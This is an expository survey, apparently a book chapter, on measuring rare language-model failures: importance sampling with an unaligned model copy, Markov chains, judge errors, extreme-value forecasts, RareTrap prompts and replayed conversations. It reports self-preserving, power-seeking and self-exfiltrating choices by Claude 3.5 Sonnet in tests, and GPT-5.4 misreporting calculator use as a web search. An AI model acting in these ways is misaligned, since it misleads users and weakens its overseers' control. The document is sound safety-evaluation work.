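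### Events with known probabilities

Checking an estimated probability of one in a billion requires knowing the true value, and crude sampling would take far too much computation to measure it. Yang's team chose events whose true probabilities can be found with less computation. In most of their 319 events, one particular token appears within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens after a prompt such as "Once upon a time". The rarest event has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The team used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

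The shortcut is to generate ordinary outputs and record, at each position, the probability the model gave the target token, stopping if the token appears. The sum of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears at all. For example, if the token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, the output contributes 10⁻⁹, whether or not the token appears. With about a million outputs per setting, the reference values for the rarest tokens had relative errors of about 1%.

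This makes the test reliable, but it also makes Iterative Unalignment unnecessary for these events. For the rarest 50-token event, the reference had a relative error of 0.74% from 1,024,000 outputs. Because the error scales with the inverse square root of the number of outputs, a thousand ordinary outputs would give an error of about 24%. Computing them would take 23 seconds, while training the altered copy for that event takes 18 minutes. The same thousand outputs would also provide estimates for every other token in the vocabulary. This shortcut doesn't exist for an event like "the answer is harmful", so the single-token results matter as a test of the method, not for the probabilities.

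To compare methods, Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate many times and take the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|.

A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The more common measure, the mean squared relative error, can give a useless method a better score than crude sampling. For a one-in-a-billion event, crude sampling with 1,000 outputs has an expected squared relative error of a million, while a program that always returned zero would have an error of 1.

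### How much the altered copy saves

The table shows how many outputs each method needed to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time. It covers GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and each entry is a geometric mean over ten events. The last column compares computing time, including the time to train the copy.

| Tokens per output | Crude Monte Carlo | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
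|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.3 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| 30 | 77.3 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| 50 | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

For ten-token outputs, this cuts the time on one graphics processor from nearly five days to about four minutes. The saving was smaller at stricter accuracy levels but stayed above 800-fold at every level compared. The median saving was 5,670-fold across both models and all single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

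Crude sampling does badly here mainly because the event must appear in the sample at least once. By the 3/n rule, an event with probability p requires about 3/p outputs for 95% confidence, which matches the figures for crude sampling. Training a copy for ten-token outputs takes as much compute as generating about 46,000 ordinary ones, so crude sampling takes less compute for any event more common than about one in 15,000.

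The cross-entropy method performed much worse than Iterative Unalignment with the same stand-in signal. In its standard weighted form, it made the token "mere" only 1.6 times as common as in ordinary outputs. Iterative Unalignment made the token about 1,000 times as common, raising it to 62% of outputs.

Events that require several tokens were harder. The saving in computing time reached 35-fold for three tokens in a set order and 11-fold for three tokens in any order. Crude sampling was easier for these events because they were far more common than those in the table, with probabilities no lower than about one in a million. The number of outputs needed is therefore a better measure of difficulty than the saving. The hardest any-order event needed 4,096 outputs, about 12 times as many as the ten-token events in the table, although it was about 100 times more common. Three tokens can appear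 in six orders, and the copy has to make all of them more likely by similar factors.

### Limits on scale

Both models are tiny by current standards, and the longest outputs had 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute these limits to the computation needed to check the method. The single-token events alone took 25 million passes through the models, each on a batch of 128 outputs. They ran Gemma-2 only on ten-token outputs, where each estimate took about four times as many outputs as with GPT-2 for similarly rare events. An agent that works for an hour may write many thousands of tokens, and each contributes a ratio to the weight. No experiment has yet shown that the penalty can keep weights stable over outputs that long.

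The method is also limited by its need for a stand-in signal. When the failure is a single token, the signal is an almost perfect guide, but when the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting a database, somebody has to design one. The researchers suggest using a condition that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command, even if most outputs that meet it are harmless. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but one that is too narrow can miss a whole way of failing and make the estimate too low. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a copy of the model to write the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of related events that allowed alternative tokens or required additional ones. The error grew as the events differed more from the one the signal described.

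### Changing one output at a time

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid training a copy. They use a Markov chain, as multilevel splitting does, and adapt a technique that physicists developed for rare molecular events:

1. Start with an ordinary output from the model.
2. Cut it at a random position and let the model write a new ending.
3. Compute a score, such as how hard the text is to read, for the old and the new version.
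4. Accept the new version with probability min(1, e^(β(new score − old score))). Otherwise keep the old one and count it again.

The acceptance rule is the same as in simulated annealing, except that it favours high scores. Because the model itself generates the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The method therefore needs only the text of the outputs, so an outside tester could use it on a commercial model if the service lets them continue a partial answer. Chains with different values of β overlap, and a reweighting step combines them to estimate how common each score is in ordinary outputs.

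Dorman's team tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They searched for hard-to-read text, as scored by a formula based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million tokens per method, the chains reached scores whose probabilities were orders of magnitude too low for crude sampling to measure. The most extreme outputs scored as hard to read without being sophisticated prose. In one, a story about a rhinoceros turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a high probability.

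Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of their estimates for the rarest scores, because doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly their full value. Strongly biased chains often got stuck on repetitive text. A cut near the beginning throws away nearly everything that made the output extreme, so the chain usually rejects the replacement.

A yes-or-no event can't guide the chains either, because all outputs without the event have the same score. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the chains their own stand-in signal and compared the two methods on five tokens in ten-token outputs. The chains' computing budget was 1.38 times that of the other method.

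| Token | True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains never produced the three rarest tokens. The standard convergence check did not detect this because it tests whether separate chains agree, and chains that all miss the same tokens can still agree.

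The comparison may understate what Markov chains can do. Even "mere" appeared only 1.7 times as often in the chains as in ordinary outputs, so the bias towards the target was weak. Yang's team used the same ten values of β, up to 1, for every token without tuning them. With a larger β, the chains might have found the rarer tokens, but they would also have been more likely to get stuck.

### Errors of the judge

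A program can check exactly whether a token appears, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. With thousands of answers per prompt, testers usually leave that decision to a language model, whose mistakes limit how rare a failure they can measure.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the effect for posts on Pinterest, where a language model labels content that breaks the rules. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

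rθ + f(1 − θ).

When failures are rare, the judge's false-positive rate f affects the measured failure rate far more than its recall r does. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A million answers then contain on average 0.9 correct flags and 100 false ones, so the measured rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. More sampling would not correct this error. It would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's false-positive rate.

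Solving the equation for θ gives a standard correction, (measured rate − f)/(r − f), but it requires a very accurate value of f. To measure a rate of one in a million to within 10%, the tester would have to know f to within 10⁻⁷. With f at 10⁻⁴, that would take about 10 billion human-labeled harmless answers. Real checks are much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made the same point. It was wrong on 3 of the 94 pairs that made different points, so the correction turns any measured rate below 3.2% into zero. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 3,000 harmless answers, its f could still be as high as 0.1% by the 3/n rule.

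The same arithmetic applies to the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400, a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 for 74% of the requests. The judge can't have erred that often on every model, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%. If the error rate was the same for both models, false flags could account for at most about 18% of requests for Llama. But the judge may be less reliable on one model's style of answer than on another's. Angell and colleagues list judge errors among their limitations.

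People can remove most false flags by reading the flagged answers. In the one-in-a-million example, they would read about 101 answers per million, which takes a day at most. With importance sampling, reviewers can start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights, since these contribute most to the estimate. Similarly, when their measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues send the posts that most influence the estimate to experts. They find that false flags are usually borderline content, so part of the remaining error comes from an unclear definition of the failure.

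Reading flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for transaction agents found only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and warns that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. If the judge flags nothing, the correction has no data to use. Looking for missed failures among ordinary answers is impractical when only one in a million is harmful. Harmful answers are common in an altered copy's output, so people can find out how many the judge misses there by labeling a few hundred answers. The result applies only to the kinds of harmful answer that the copy produces.

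## Rare failures across many prompts and forecasts for deployment

A deployed language model answers millions of different prompts, and most of them never lead to a given failure. Its overall failure probability is an average over prompts,

p = Σ b(x) p(x),

where b(x) is the share of traffic made up of prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that a sampled answer to x is a failure. The model determines p(x) but has no influence on b(x). Suppose it gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 requests for dangerous chemistry and never to anything else. If one prompt in 10,000 is such a request, one answer in 10 million is harmful. On a chemistry forum, where the share might be one in 100, it is one answer in 100,000. Someone therefore has to say which prompts occur and how often, just as the Autoware researchers had to model traffic before they could state a crash rate.

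### Random strings of tokens

The simplest prompt distribution is one that a short program can generate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used eight of these, including random hexadecimal characters and Spanish words drawn independently by frequency. They tested models with one to four layers that always output the most likely next token, and estimated how often a random prompt leads to a particular token. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could use up to 65,536 runs. The reference values came from 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. The rarest tokens appear only about four times in that many runs, so their reference values have an error close to 50%.

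Two of their methods use importance sampling and must find prompts that produce the token. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), needs no such prompts. Just before outputting a token, the network represents the prompt as a list of 512 numbers, its activations. QLD records these lists for random prompts and splits each into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This works only if the two parts are roughly independent.

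Importance sampling did better in these tests, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

The ranking of the methods depends on how the scoring treats errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because their methods often returned zero, they first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

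*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced this score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. It also applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, QLD did best because its estimates tend to be too high. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution had the wrong tails, most visibly for hexadecimal prompts.

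### The riskiest query

Random tokens are unlike what people type, and a single output token is a poor model of harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study more realistic prompts and instead ask how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be if a developer has tested 1,000 similar ones.

Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. This is p(x) in the formula above. A query that has produced only refusals may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred, and the difference shows how close it is to working. They convert each probability to a score,

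ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and can take any value, so a forecast of the score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples. Suppose that the highest of n independent scores, after shifting and rescaling, settles into a fixed shape as n grows. The highest of 10n scores is also the highest of ten such maxima, so taking a maximum again must leave the shape unchanged. Only three families of distributions have this property. One applies to heavy tails, one mainly to values with an upper limit, and the *Gumbel distribution* to many cases in between. For a Gumbel distribution, the probability that a score is below x is

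G(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

Raising G to the power n gives the distribution of the highest of n scores, which is the same curve moved up by β ln n. Far out in the tail, the probability of exceeding x is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Setting this to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = μ + β ln n.

A plot of this score against the logarithm of n is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

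For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the top 0.1% above 0.00034. At these thresholds, −ln p is 16 and 8, so a tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p and adds 0.69 to the score. The last three rows of the table extend this line.

| Queries | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|---|
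| 100 | 16 | −2.77 | 0.00000011 |
| 1,000 | 8 | −2.08 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 | 4 | −1.39 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |

The same line implies that about one query in 3.4 million would have an elicitation probability above 50%. It also implies that if the model answered each of 100,000 queries once, it would give 0.9 harmful answers on average, with a 60% chance of at least one. This chance is far above the 14% for the riskiest query alone because the smaller probabilities of many other queries add up. Jones and colleagues also observed that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit a harmful answer.

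### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tested two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which the model's token probabilities give without any sampling. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answer to multiple-choice questions. (Self-exfiltration means copying its own weights or important information elsewhere.)

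The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
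| Misaligned actions: riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line was better throughout, but its errors for misuse were large. Its forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with evaluations of 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

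Much of this error comes from fitting only ten points. Even an efficient estimate of the slope from the ten highest values is typically off by about a third. In the example, an error of that size puts the forecast for 100,000 queries anywhere from 4% to 28%. If the riskiest of the first 1,000 queries had a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ instead of e⁻⁸, as could easily happen when the failure is a specific sentence, the same slope error would put the forecast anywhere from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0018.

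A specific sentence is also a narrow definition of harm, since the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. When the highest rate for any query was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The sampling takes a lot of compute, but importance sampling of the kind Angell and colleagues used could reduce it.

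### When the line bends

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than the evaluation used, for instance from 100 queries to 90,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

The theory guarantees a straight line only over short distances, not over distances like these. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, and treat a Gumbel limit as enough to make the tail straight. But the maximum of normally distributed scores also tends to a Gumbel distribution, and their tail keeps getting steeper. If the scores in the example were normal and matched the first two rows, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a probability of 6.4%, about half the forecast. This steepening makes forecasts too high, and the error grows with distance.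 Jones and colleagues report this pattern in a related experiment, where they used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and it can happen because no statistical method can extrapolate to a kind of query that its data do not contain. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these, in which case the trick does not affect the ten highest scores. The forecast for 10,000 queries would still be 1.8%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has an elicitation probability of 50%.

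The forecasts also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Users change what they ask as models become more capable, and attackers change their queries in response to the answers they get. The attackers in the study did not adapt, because a model generated all the queries for a question independently from the same instructions. An attacker who keeps refining a promising query is running a falsification search, and may need far fewer attempts than forecast.

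### RareTrap

Multilevel splitting can reach rare failures without extrapolation, but it has to make small changes to a disturbance, and there is no obvious way to change a prompt by a small amount. RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced in September 2026, makes the changes to a list of numbers and converts the list to text:

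1. Draw 200 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, apply a fixed random rotation to the numbers and map the result to a point in the embedding space of a small language model. In this space, every token of that model's vocabulary has its own location.
3. Pick the token nearest to each point and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the tested model and measure how severe the answer is.

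Eshra and colleagues call the small model a surrogate, although it only supplies the tokens and does not imitate the tested model. The method needs only black-box access to the tested model, so it also works on commercial models.

They measured two failures that waste computing power. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, with the score

r = 1 − D₂D₃D₄,

where D₂ is the share of two-token sequences in the answer that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for three and four tokens. An answer fails if r is at least 0.99, for example if only 21% of the sequences of each length are distinct.

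The test begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, it stops and reports the share that failed. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts and applies multilevel splitting to the severity of the answer, with a level probability of 0.1. Each further level takes 900 new runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last population reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs.

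The next table gives the estimated probability of each failure for the ten open models. All ten received prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. The columns headed "other" give results for prompts built from the tested model's own vocabulary or, for the last two models, from that of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The run counts are for long answers to the Qwen3-0.6B prompts.

| Tested model | Long answer, Qwen3-0.6B | Runs | Long answer, other | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, other |
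|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 200 | 35% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1,900 | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 1,900 | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 2,800 | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
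| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

The researchers tested the commercial models only for long answers to Qwen3-0.6B prompts. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 1.3%, estimated from 1,900 runs. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the probability was 0.034% at high effort, and 0.023% at medium effort with a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens. Both Claude estimates came from 3,700 runs. These figures don't show which company's model is more reliable, because the reasoning settings differ and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude.

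Most of these failures are too common for splitting to help much. At a rate of 1.3%, 1,900 ordinary runs would contain about 25 failures and give a relative error of 20%. For Claude at high effort, though, 3,700 ordinary runs would contain only about one failure. Splitting has a relative error of about 26% in that case, using the correction for correlated chains described earlier with γ = 2, and matching that would take roughly 12 times as many ordinary runs. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against crude Monte Carlo, found good agreement, and claim accuracy only within the range those checks covered.

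### What the RareTrap numbers refer to

The estimates in the table depend strongly on the source of the prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, changing the vocabulary raised the probability of a long answer from 0.93% to 54.5%. The source also affects how models compare. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B were about equally prone to repetition on Qwen3-0.6B prompts, but on the other prompts Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's probability of repetition was seven times higher.

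Settings that sound like technical details have similar effects. With Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the probability of a long answer from Qwen3-14B fell from 1.0% to 0.09% as the prompt length rose from 20 to 80 tokens. With 40-token prompts, it rose from 0.08% to 0.55% as the list of random numbers grew from 100 to 400. With a simpler mapping from numbers to tokens, which ignores how the vocabulary is arranged, the median length of Nemotron-Nano-9B's answers to prompts from its own vocabulary fell from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens.

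Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the failures happen in deployment. The prompts are unreadable strings of characters from several writing systems, which hardly any user would send. The 100% result for Phi-4-reasoning means that all 200 such strings led to a runaway answer, and it doesn't show how often ordinary questions would. The probabilities are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same distribution, for example to check whether a fix has reduced runaway answers. An improvement on that distribution may still not carry over to other prompts.

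### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can take test prompts from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

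OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Simulating deployment was most useful when behaviour changed. With GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 11 of all 20 categories. The preregistered test showed no overall advantage.

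Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live service, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. They calculate that the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

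Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. These results suggest that an outdated sample of real prompts can still give a useful estimate, though the failures differ from RareTrap's, so the figures are not directly comparable with RareTrap's. Realistic prompts are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

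Replaying conversations is crude Monte Carlo, so it is poor at detecting rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling over real prompts, which means sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one in 10 million conversations fails, and a filter selects 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the failures. If half of a million simulated conversations come from the selected 1%, they contain 4.5 failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a million conversations sampled normally. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, which gives an estimate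 of about 0.9 in 10 million with a relative error of 47%. The remaining tenth of the failures would appear in only about one such experiment in 200, so the estimate would usually be slightly too low. If the filter caught only a tenth of the failures, most experiments would contain none at all. Reweighting old conversations also cannot reveal failures that depend on a tool the previous model did not have.
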